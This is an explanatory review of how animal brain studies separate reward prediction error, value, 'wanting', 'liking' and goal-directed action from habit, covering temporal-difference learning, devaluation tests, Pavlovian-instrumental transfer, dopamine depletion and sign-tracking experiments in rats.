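# How Animal Brains Separate Reward Prediction, Wanting and Goals, and What Carries Over to Artificial Agents

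## Value, prediction error, wanting and goals: the terms and the brain regions

An animal that works for a reward has to estimate how much reward is coming, correct the estimate when it proves wrong, be motivated to get the reward, and steer towards a particular place or object. Neuroscientists study these functions mainly in rats, mice and monkeys, by recording from or interfering with a group of connected brain regions often called the reward system. The chemical messenger dopamine is central to that system. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward by trial and error.

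These functions are hard to tell apart because they normally change together. A rat that expects a large meal also runs faster and heads more reliably for the meal's location, so brain activity that correlates with one of these tends to correlate with the others. Separating them requires experiments that change one while holding the others constant. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a signal inside an artificial agent is an estimate of reward or the target that the agent pursues.

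### Value and prediction error

The *value* of a state or an action is the amount of future reward expected from it, usually discounted for delay. A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. Temporal-difference learning, which Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives step by step, uses such errors to learn values. At each step the algorithm computes

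δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the animal is leaving, s′ is the state it enters, and r is the reward it gets on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of the value of those two states. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of future reward for each step of delay. The result, δ (delta), is the prediction error. The algorithm changes V(s) by a fraction of δ, and that fraction is called the learning rate. Jensen suggests that γ can be read as a survival probability, so that γ = 0.9 means a 10% risk at every step that the opportunity vanishes.

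Suppose a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze steps from the start to the junction, then into the left arm, then to a food cup worth a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and for simplicity the rat corrects each error in full. All values start at zero, so the only error on the first run is the 1 at the cup, which raises the left arm's value to 1. On the second run an error appears on the step into that arm (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9), and on the third run on the step to the junction (0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81). From the fourth run onwards, the start, the junction and the left arm have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and all three errors are zero because the rat fully predicts the food. Dopamine neurons show a similar backward shift during learning, which is how this algorithm became important to neuroscience.

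This kind of learning is *model-free*. The animal stores values and looks them up when it acts, which is quick, but the values change only through new experience. In *model-based* learning, the animal keeps a model of the world (which action leads where, and what reward is there) and uses it to calculate values when it chooses. This takes more computation but adapts faster. Jensen simulated both in a small grid and moved the goal after 40 episodes. The model-based agent quickly found a new route, while the temporal-difference agent had no comparable way to adjust. Jensen had updated the model-based agent's record of where the reward was, so the simulation shows how a model helps an agent that already knows the goal has moved.

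The successor representation is a halfway scheme that stores how often the animal can expect to visit each place and, separately, the reward at each. When the food changes, only the stored rewards have to change. The scheme fails if the new food is somewhere the animal's old way of moving rarely took it.

### Wanting, liking and goals

*Incentive salience*, or "wanting", is the power of a reward or its cue to attract an animal and drive pursuit. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) dates the name to 1989, when it was introduced with a proposal that dopamine neurons belong to a system that gives neutral events their motivational pull. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses the quotation marks to distinguish "wanting" from ordinary desire, the considered wish for an outcome. The two usually have the same target,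 but a person with an addiction can feel a strong urge to take a drug while sincerely wishing to quit. "Wanting" also depends on the state of the body, so thirst strengthens the pull of a drink even if the animal has learned nothing new about it.

*"Liking"* is the immediate pleasure reaction to a reward. Experimenters measure it in rats by facial and mouth movements, such as licking the lips after something sweet, without having to settle what the rat consciously feels. Not everyone accepts the split between liking and wanting. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that one specification of a rewarding object accounts for both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives.

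A *goal* is the particular outcome, place or state towards which an animal organises and adjusts its behaviour, and the animal may reach it by different routes. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) call an action goal-directed only if the animal knows what the action brings about in the present situation and uses an internal representation of the desired outcome to select and regulate it. A *habit* is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The standard way to tell goal-directed actions from habits is outcome devaluation, which means spoiling the reward and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

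Value is a quantity, so food on the left and water on the right could both have a value of 0.81, whereas a goal specifies a particular outcome.

### Three changes to the maze

If the experimenter moves the food to the right arm while the rat watches, the goal changes, and a model-based rat turns right on its next run. The start is still worth 0.81 and the junction 0.9, because the food is as large and as far away as before. A rat that relies on stored values goes left, finds an empty cup and registers an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Its values at the start and the junction fall, then recover as it learns the new route. For this rat, the values before and after the move match only if the experimenter compares well-trained behaviour in both cases.

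If the food stays on the left but the rat eats until it is full, wanting falls, and the rat may not bother to leave the start. It still remembers where the food is, as its behavior will show when it is hungry again. Whether value also falls depends on how the rat computes it. A model-based calculation now assigns the food almost no value, so the value of going left falls too. A stored value stays at 0.81 until the rat has tried the food while full. Satiety therefore separates wanting from knowledge of the food's location, but it does not reliably separate wanting from value.

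Now suppose the rat is hungry again and the cup holds twice the reward. On the next run, the error at the cup is 2 + 0 − 1 = +1. As the rat learns, the three values climb to 1.62, 1.8 and 2, and the errors return to zero. The rat heads for the same cup throughout, so its goal stays the same while the error and values change. It probably also runs faster, so a bigger reward alone cannot separate value from wanting.

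### The brain regions

The midbrain dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring areas near the base of the brain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Those in the ventral tegmental area project mainly to the nucleus accumbens, and those in the substantia nigra to the dorsal striatum. Not all cells in these areas release dopamine. *The effect of reward on motor learning* puts the share in the ventral tegmental area at 60–65%, so an experimenter who places an electrode there still has to establish what kind of neuron it has reached.

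The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex. Its upper part, the dorsal striatum, has strong links with areas that control movement, and its lower part, the ventral striatum, contains the nucleus accumbens. The wiring diagram in *Dopamine* shows that in rodents the accumbens receives dense input from the medial prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region involved in learning about good and bad events.

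The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobe, and it sends connections to both divisions of the striatum. The orbitofrontal cortex is its underside, just above the eye sockets. In primates it sends connections to the ventral striatum, and it may supply dopamine neurons with some of the information they use to compute prediction errors. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe in humans and under the rear part of the cortex in rats. It contains neurons that fire when the animal is in particular places, and it connects to the accumbens and the prefrontal cortex.

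Lesion studies that Jensen reviews link model-free learning to the outer part of the dorsal striatum (the dorsolateral striatum), and model-based choice to the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the inner part of the dorsal striatum. This division is approximate. Verschure and colleagues argue that no single "goal nucleus" exists and that goal-directed choice depends on many interacting areas.

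### Recording, switching and decoding

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which a fine wire next to a neuron can detect. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) implanted a movable bundle of ten wires, each 25 micrometres thick, in each of six rats. Software assigned the spikes to individual cells by their shape, and the experimenters compared each cell's firing with the events of the task. Newer silicon electrodes have hundreds of recording sites. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports recordings of 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, made by twelve laboratories with 699 of these electrodes.

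Optogenetics lets experimenters control neurons instead of only recording their activity. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of cell, such as dopamine neurons, and run an optical fibre to the region. Depending on the protein, a flash of light then makes those cells fire or silences them within milliseconds, leaving neighbouring cells largely unaffected.

Decoding works in the other direction. Researchers train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict a variable from the spikes, then test it on trials left out of training. *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity*, for instance, uses recordings from mice to predict which way the animal will turn a wheel. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the variable, but it takes an intervention to show whether the brain uses that information.

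### Single and double dissociations

A *dissociation* is a result in which one signal or behaviour changes while another that normally accompanies it stays the same. In a single dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs performance on one task but not on another. This doesn't establish that the two tasks rely on different processes, because one task may be harder, or its score more sensitive, so that mild damage to a shared process shows up only there. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a barometer with a needle that sticks, so that the pressure may have changed although the reading has not. Any psychological measure can miss a change in this way.

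A double dissociation adds a second manipulation with the opposite effect. The classic case in rats uses a plus-shaped maze, with rats starting from opposite arms. In the place task, the food is always in the same arm. In the response task, the rat must always turn the same way to reach it, such as to the right, so the rewarded arm depends on where the rat started. Damage to the hippocampus impairs performance on the place task but not the response task, and damage to the dorsolateral striatum does the reverse. This pairing is useful because both tasks make similar demands on motivation, the senses and movement, and differ mainly in what the rat has to remember (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*).

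A single process cannot explain both scores if more of it never makes either score worse. The rats with hippocampal damage do worse on the place task than the rats with striatal damage, so they would have to have less of the process. But they do better on the response task, so they would also have to have more of it. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general proof, which allows measures to stay flat as the process increases, as long as they never fall. The argument does not establish two self-contained modules, because simulated networks without separate modules can also produce double dissociations (*Systemic neuropsychology*).

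The same reasoning applies to neural signals. In the T-maze, activity that changes when the food moves from left to right, but not when the amount doubles, behaves like a goal signal. Activity with the opposite pattern behaves like a value signal.

### Why a correlation can mislead

A neuron that fires more when a larger reward is on offer may be signaling the reward's value or the animal's motivation, meaning how hard it is about to try. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson that separates the two by threatening a penalty as well as offering a reward. Cues told monkeys whether success on an eye-movement task would earn one drop of juice or three, and whether failure would bring a time-out of one second or eight. The monkeys were faster and more accurate when either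 the reward or the penalty was large, so motivation was high in both conditions, while value was highest with the large reward and lowest with the large penalty. The average activity of 176 orbitofrontal neurons followed value, while activity in a sample of 135 neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, followed motivation.

Bissonette, Burton and colleagues ran a similar test in rats, with bitter quinine as the threat, and found both patterns in the ventral striatum. Of 333 neurons, 111 fired more during the odours that signalled what was at stake. Of these, 57 also fired more when the reward arrived, and their average activity tracked value. Another 34 fired less when it arrived, and their average activity tracked motivation. The evidence for the motivation group is weaker than its average suggests, because only 21% of its neurons, about seven, individually fired more for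 the quinine threat than for a small reward without the threat.

Slow drift in firing rates can also produce a false match. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, unrelated to any task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as neurons that carry the value of one particular action, when just under 10% were expected by chance. Simulated neurons that did carry action values were classified as such at the same rate. The false matches arise because learned values also change slowly, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance. The paper also showed that a neuron that carries the *policy*, here the animal's current tendency to choose one side, can be misclassified as a value neuron. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter test to recordings from the basal ganglia,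 the group of structures that includes the striatum, they no longer found the action-value signal.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, answered with several stricter tests on their own recordings. Fewer neurons showed action-value signals under these tests, but the signals remained in most of the rat brain regions they examined, though not in the dorsolateral striatum. Many of the neurons that responded to action value also responded to policy or to the overall value of the situation. The share that responded to action value alone ranged from zero to 23%, depending on the region.

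## Behavioural tests for whether an animal is pursuing a goal

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. An observer cannot tell which while the rat stays hungry and pressing keeps producing food. Psychologists find out by changing how much the rat values the food, or whether pressing produces it, and then measuring whether the rat still presses.

### Outcome devaluation

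The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter either gives the rat the food followed by an injection of lithium chloride to make it ill, or lets it eat the food until it has had enough. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than a suitable control animal, it must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is no longer worth having.

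The choice of control matters because illness or a full stomach could make a rat sluggish in general. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had earned, and the other to the free food. In the unrewarded test, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing came from what the rats knew about the lever. If the food had only strengthened a link between the lever and the movement, an aversion acquired away from the lever would not have reduced pressing.

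When researchers use satiety to devalue a food, they usually use a second food as the control. Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, trained rats to press one lever for pellets and another for a sugar solution. The rats had free access to one of the foods for an hour, followed by a ten-minute test with both levers and no food. Healthy rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, used two flavours of a nutritional drink in the same way. After limited training, mice pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than when they had filled up on the other.

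The test has to be unrewarded because a rat that receives the spoiled food for pressing can learn to stop. In Corbit and Balleine's experiment, twenty rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala pressed the two levers at similar rates in the unrewarded test. When the levers delivered food again, the rats came to favour the lever for the food they had not just eaten, and the preference was statistically clear by the tenth minute. They could tell the foods apart, and when offered food directly they ate less of the one they had already filled up on. But they did not use that change in appetite to choose a lever until they had experienced the results of pressing again.

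### Contingency degradation

Verschure and colleagues call an animal goal-directed only if it knows what its action causes and wants that result. Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the food, while contingency degradation changes the causal link between the action and the food, leaving the food's value the same.

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.1 in any second when it presses a lever, and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets with the same probability in the seconds without a press. Pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely, so a rat that keeps track of what its action achieves should press less, while a rat pressing out of habit should continue, at least for a while.

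Unlike in devaluation, the rat can discover the new arrangement only by experiencing it, so a gradual decline in pressing may reflect new learning. Free food also draws the rat to the food cup, which leaves less time for pressing. Training two levers for two foods, then giving only one of the foods for free, controls for this distraction because eating interferes with both actions, but only one has lost its effect. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that researchers regard insensitivity to both procedures as the mark of a habit, but mostly use devaluation in practice.

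### The animal may have to taste the food again

A devaluation test depends on the rat having learned the food's new value beforehand. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that this can require tasting the food again. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill. In the unrewarded test, the rats kept pressing unless they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. Balleine and Dickinson called this step *incentive learning*. The illness changes how the sucrose will taste, but the rat finds out only when it next drinks some. Changes in hunger and thirst likewise did not affect lever pressing until the rats had consumed the food or drink in the new state.

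Robert Rescorla got a conflicting result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. Pairing one food with illness once was enough to make the rats perform the action that earned it less, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, traced the conflict to the apparatus. In Balleine and Dickinson's earlier experiments, but not in Rescorla's, the rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, so the lever press was one step removed from the food.

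To test this explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose. Eight received lithium chloride, which causes illness, straight after the sucrose session. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown to preserve the sucrose's appeal. In the next day's unrewarded test, the first group performed the second action, the one closest to the sucrose, less than the other group did, but performed the first action just as much. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill and half of them tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. The paper attributes the immediate drop in the second action to a Pavlovian influence, meaning one that depends on learned signals for the reward. This influence resembles "wanting", which thirst can strengthen without new learning.

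A goal-directed rat knows what a lever produces, but it relies on a memory of that outcome's value, acquired through incentive learning, and the memory can be out of date. The rat may therefore keep working for a food it would now reject, even though it has not formed a habit. Parkes and Balleine (2013), in *Incentive memory*, report evidence that the basolateral amygdala encodes these outcome values and the insular cortex retrieves them when the animal chooses.

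### Does practice turn actions into habits?

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, whereas extensively trained rats pressed just as often for the devalued food. Many researchers concluded that repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits. Adams's rats had worked on a ratio schedule, which delivers food after a certain number of presses, and Watson and colleagues say the effect has been hard to repeat on such schedules. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats working for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation, on average, after at least 100 sessions. With practice, sensitivity fell in some rats and rose in others.

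Insensitivity to devaluation appears more readily on interval schedules, where the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Pressing faster therefore earns little extra. Insensitivity is also more common when the rat has just one lever and when a distinct signal marks each opportunity to press. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of every trial. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive when retested after six.

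Signals may also explain why rats with two levers usually remain goal-directed. Watson and colleagues suggest that in most two-lever experiments no signal in the box indicates which lever to press, so neither press becomes tied to a particular stimulus. Rats in *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control* learned to press one lever after a two-second signal and another after an eight-second signal, and overtraining did make them insensitive to devaluation, which fits this suggestion. But *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes lever pressing in rats that is insensitive to devaluation from the beginning, so long practice is not always necessary.

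The evidence in people is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits experimentally. A common human task uses pictures of fruit to signal which of two keys will earn points. The experimenter then announces that some outcomes now lose points, and counts how often people still press for them. People make these slips, but in several studies longer training did not produce more of them.

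One reply is that practice does build habits, but people override them when they have time to think. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick and others in which people learned a separate key for each of four symbols. Some practised only until they were competent, while others completed 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. People with long training tended to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the correct one when they had more time. The short-training group did not make these slips, so the extra practice had an effect that an untimed test would have missed.

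A group average can also hide habits in individuals. In a human study by Eva Pool and colleagues, participants on average responded less for the devalued food than for the other food, which would normally count as goal-directed behaviour. But about two thirds of them responded roughly equally for both foods, and the other third produced the group difference.

### What insensitivity to devaluation can prove

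Researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference between how much an animal responds for a devalued food and for a valued one. A small experiment or a long test can miss a real difference. In a long test, unrewarded pressing dies away, and the gap between the two conditions tends to shrink with it. Even when there is truly no difference, the cause may not be habit. The rat may be confused, may never have learned which action earns which food, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming.

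Lesions provide better evidence because they can restore sensitivity to devaluation as well as remove it. Damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum makes goal-directed rats insensitive, while damage to the outer part makes habitual rats sensitive again. The second result is hard to explain by confusion or ignorance, since the rats must have known what the lever produced all along. Christina Gremel and Rui Costa also trained mice to make essentially the same lever press for the same pellets in two settings, and the mice were goal-directed in one and habitual in the other.

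Ruth Colwill found more direct evidence that a stimulus can become linked to a movement. Her rats learned to poke their noses into a hole when a light came on and to pull a handle when a tone sounded, both for the same food. They then learned to press a lever for sucrose and pull a chain for a starch solution. Finally, without the light or tone, they earned sucrose for the nose poke and starch for the handle pull. In the test, the light selectively affected lever pressing and the tone selectively affected chain pulling, although the rats had never experienced those combinations. Memory of the original food cannot explain this, because both signals had been paired with the same food. The light must have evoked the nose poke, which shared an outcome with the lever press.

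Some psychologists doubt that apparent habits are really habits. Jan De Houwer suggests that cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn, a standard example of habit, may believe that popcorn completes the outing even when it is stale. They would then be pursuing a goal that the experimenter had failed to devalue by making the popcorn stale. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test used in earlier human studies and found that participants knew things about the outcomes that could have guided their seemingly habitual choices. Watson and colleagues reply that people also clearly act against their intentions, for example by driving to work at the weekend when they meant to visit a friend.

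Sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence that an animal uses knowledge of the outcome, but insensitivity alone does not identify which other process drives the behaviour. The animal could keep pressing because it is a model-free learner whose stored value for the action is still high, or because a pure stimulus–response link triggers the action without using any value. Kevin Miller and colleagues argue that theorists should stop treating these processes as the same thing, and that habits arise from repeating a movement, regardless of the reward it produced.

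### Cues that steer or energise an action

Signals for food can affect lever pressing even when the animal never needed them to earn anything. Researchers study this with *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. A rat learns that certain sounds precede certain foods, and separately learns to press levers for food. The experimenter then plays the sounds while the levers are available but deliver nothing. Campese and Laurent (2023) explain in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* that a cue can energise actions that earn any reward of the same broad kind (*general* transfer) or steer the animal towards the action that earns the specific outcome the cue predicts (*specific* transfer).

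Corbit and Balleine measured specific and general transfer in the same rats. Each rat learned to press two levers that earned different foods, and heard three sounds, two paired with those foods and one with a third food. In intact rats, the sound paired with a lever's own food raised pressing on that lever more than the sound paired with the other lever's food did (specific transfer). The sound paired with the third food, which neither lever earned, raised pressing generally (general transfer). Damage to the basolateral amygdala abolished specific transfer and spared general transfer, while damage to the neighbouring central nucleus did the reverse.

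This double dissociation helped to settle a dispute about which part of the amygdala is needed for transfer. Laboratories that used one lever and one cue had found the central nucleus essential, probably because they were measuring general transfer. Those that used two levers and two foods had implicated the basolateral part. The evidence for the central nucleus is less secure. The groups contained only 10 to 12 rats, and the paper gives "p < 0.38", presumably a misprint, for a difference it calls significant.

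Corbit and Balleine later found a similar split within the nucleus accumbens, between its core and the surrounding shell. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* summarises the lesion results, which appear below with those for the amygdala.

| Damaged area | Choice after devaluation | Specific transfer | General transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Lost | Lost | Spared |
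| Central amygdala | Spared | Spared | Lost |
| Accumbens core | Lost | Spared | Lost |
| Accumbens shell | Spared | Lost | Spared |

The results for the shell show that a rat can lose the ability to use a cue to select an action while still choosing according to what the foods are worth. *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons*, published in 2025, confirmed this with optogenetics. The experimenters used light to silence shell neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, during half of the sounds. Specific transfer disappeared only during those sounds. Silencing the same neurons did not affect the rats' choices after devaluation. Silencing neurons with the other main type, D2, also abolished specific transfer.

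It is less clear whether specific transfer depends on wanting the food. Corbit and Balleine cite several experiments in which a cue still favoured the matching action after its food had lost its value, as if the cue signalled which food was coming without making the rat want it. But *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* found that satiety weakens the effect. If the earlier experiments are right, a cue can direct a rat towards a food it no longer wants, so knowing which outcome guides an action would not show that the animal is pursuing that outcome as a goal.

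## Experiments that separate liking, wanting and learning

Lever pressing shows how hard a rat will work for a food, but not how much the rat enjoys it. To measure pleasure separately from motivation, experimenters need a test that does not require the animal to seek anything. The usual one is the *taste reactivity* test. Berridge and Robinson used it in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) to find out whether rats with almost no dopamine still enjoy food.

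### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

The experimenter runs a solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films the reaction and scores it in slow motion. Sugar makes the rat stick out its tongue, rhythmically or to the side, and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and rub its chin. Human newborns, apes and monkeys react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, so the test works even on an animal that refuses to eat.

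Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and some neuroscientists doubt that they measure it at all. Rats still make them after surgery that disconnects the brainstem from the forebrain, which suggests that the reactions are reflexes. Berridge and Robinson reply that in an intact rat the forebrain evaluates the taste and controls the reaction. An intact rat that becomes ill after a sweet drink later gapes at the drink, but a rat with a disconnected forebrain never learns to do so.

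The reactions seem to reflect how much a rat likes a taste, not just how sweet or bitter it is. The best evidence for this comes from people. Hunger makes them rate sweet things as more pleasant but no sweeter, and people who have developed an aversion to a sweet food say that it still tastes sweet but is now unpleasant. Hunger and learned aversions change rats' reactions in the same direction as people's ratings of pleasantness. The reactions also reflect more than whether the rat will swallow, because a rat that has eaten its fill refuses more food without showing extra disgust. This evidence supports using the reactions to measure "liking" for tastes, but not for drugs or mates.

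### Removing dopamine and raising it

Berridge and Robinson injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They injected it at a point where the fibres to the accumbens and the dorsal striatum run close together. Of the 28 treated rats, 12 refused all food throughout the tests, and the experimenters kept them alive by tube feeding. These 12 had lost on average 90% of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74% in the accumbens. Three of them had lost about 99% or more in both.

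The 12 rats reacted to sugar and quinine much as untreated rats did, and they showed more pleasure at a strong sugar solution than at a weak one. Eight of them were then given a new sweet drink followed by lithium chloride, and this was done three times. Their reactions to the drink turned from pleasure to disgust, as they did in the control rats. This showed that the forebrain still controlled their reactions and that they could still learn about a reward. However, they learned a new dislike, and the paper leaves open whether they could have learned a new "like". In the last experiment, the sedative diazepam, which makes tastes more pleasant to normal rats, increased pleasure reactions in the depleted rats too. These reactions roughly tripled in the three most depleted rats, but with so few animals the change was not statistically significant.

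These rats would have starved beside a full dish, yet they still reacted to sugar with pleasure. Losing dopamine also impairs movement, but that is unlikely to fully explain why they didn't eat, because they could still make the mouth and paw movements that eating requires. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes similar evidence from mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. These mice readily climb the walls of their cage but starve when surrounded by food, unless they receive daily doses of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine. When helped to eat, they consume normal amounts and still prefer sugar.

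Some early results conflicted with this picture. Parker and colleagues found that pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, gradually reduced pleasure reactions to tastes that lasted more than a few minutes. When they re-examined the effect with Berridge's laboratory, the crucial evidence did not replicate.

Raising dopamine increases wanting but not liking. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge review several examples in *Dissecting components of reward* (2009). Susana Peciña and others studied mice with a mutation that slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons. These mice pursued sweet rewards more than ordinary mice did, but showed no more pleasure at the taste. Injecting amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, into the accumbens has a similar effect. In a Pavlovian-instrumental transfer test, it made rats work harder for sugar, but only while a sugar cue was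 present, and it did not increase their pleasure reactions.

### Opioid sites that raise "liking"

These results depend on the taste test being able to detect an increase in liking, and experiments with opioids show that it can. Injecting DAMGO, a drug that activates one type of opioid receptor, into a particular part of the accumbens shell doubles or triples a rat's pleasure reactions to sugar. This "hotspot" is about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the accumbens. A second hotspot is in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the accumbens's output. In both places the drug also doubles how much the rat eats.

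Almost everywhere else in the accumbens, DAMGO increases eating just as much but does not increase liking. At one site further back in the shell, it reduces pleasure reactions while still making the rat eat more. A single reward process cannot easily explain these opposite effects. The same experiments show that dopamine is not the only chemical messenger that drives wanting.

### Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

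A cue that predicts food usually also becomes attractive. In 2011, Shelly Flagel and colleagues separated prediction from attraction by using a difference between individual rats. In the standard procedure, a metal lever slides into the box for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish. The rat gets the food whatever it does. With training, some rats, called *sign-trackers*, approach the lever, sniff it and bite it. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the dish as soon as the lever appears. ("Goal" here means the place where food arrives, and going there does not prove that the rat is goal-directed in the sense that devaluation experiments test.) Both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food.

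Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in the accumbens during this training. In sign-trackers, the response moved from the food to the lever, as expected under the prediction-error account. In goal-trackers, the food continued to trigger dopamine release even though the rats had learned that it was coming. If the response depended only on how well the lever predicted food, the response should have moved in both groups.

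Blocking dopamine receptors prevented rats from learning to sign-track but left goal-tracking intact. Dopamine also matters after rats have learned to sign-track. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) describes an experiment by Benjamin Saunders and Terry Robinson, who injected a dopamine blocker into the accumbens core of trained rats. The higher the dose, the less the rats approached the lever, while their visits to the dish hardly changed.

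Later work found a less clear split between sign-tracking and goal-tracking. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a clicking sound to produce goal-tracking. Rats needed working D1 receptors to learn either response, but blocking D2 receptors impaired only learning about the lever. Goal-tracking may therefore depend on dopamine, but less than sign-tracking does.

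A rival explanation of the whole pattern is that the two kinds of rat learn in different ways. Sign-trackers would rely mainly on model-free learning, which dopamine errors train, and goal-trackers mainly on a model of what follows what. The 2014 simulations combined two learning systems and reproduced the effects of the dopamine blocker. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) fits this explanation, because a stored value should survive when the food is spoiled. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) notes that another group has since disputed the devaluation result. If the rival explanation is right, the lever's pull might be only a stored value.

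### A cue for disgustingly salty water

Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested that possibility directly in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. (This is Mike Robinson; Terry Robinson co-wrote the 1998 paper.) They taught 12 rats that one lever, together with a sound, predicted that a salt solution three times as salty as seawater would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar solution and a third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

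After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the body lose sodium and crave salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they reacted to it with pleasure. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

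Temporal-difference learning cannot produce this result from stored values. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1.3. Nothing happens between the last training session and the test to change that value, so the rat should still avoid the lever. Omitting the expected salt would produce a positive error of 0 + 0 − (−1.3) = 1.3, but only after the lever had appeared, and repeated omissions would raise the value no higher than zero, making the lever neutral. The lever would become attractive only if something good followed it, and the rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state.

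The role of dopamine in this reversal is less certain. In a separate group of rats, seeing the lever while short of salt increased a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area, the accumbens and several connected regions. The marker does not show which of those cells, if any, caused the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not change salt appetite. That experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, so it does not show whether a cue for salt needs dopamine to become attractive.

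### A bodily factor that rescales reward

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed how such a reversal could work. In their model, the brain calculates how much a cue is "wanted" at the moment the cue appears, by combining what the animal has learned with a factor κ (kappa) that represents the current state of the body:

Ṽ(s) = r̃ + γV(s′)

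Ṽ(s) is the cue's motivational value, and r̃ is the learned reward r after adjustment by κ. The last term is the discounted stored value of whatever comes next, which κ leaves alone. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

r̃ = κr  or  r̃ = r + log κ

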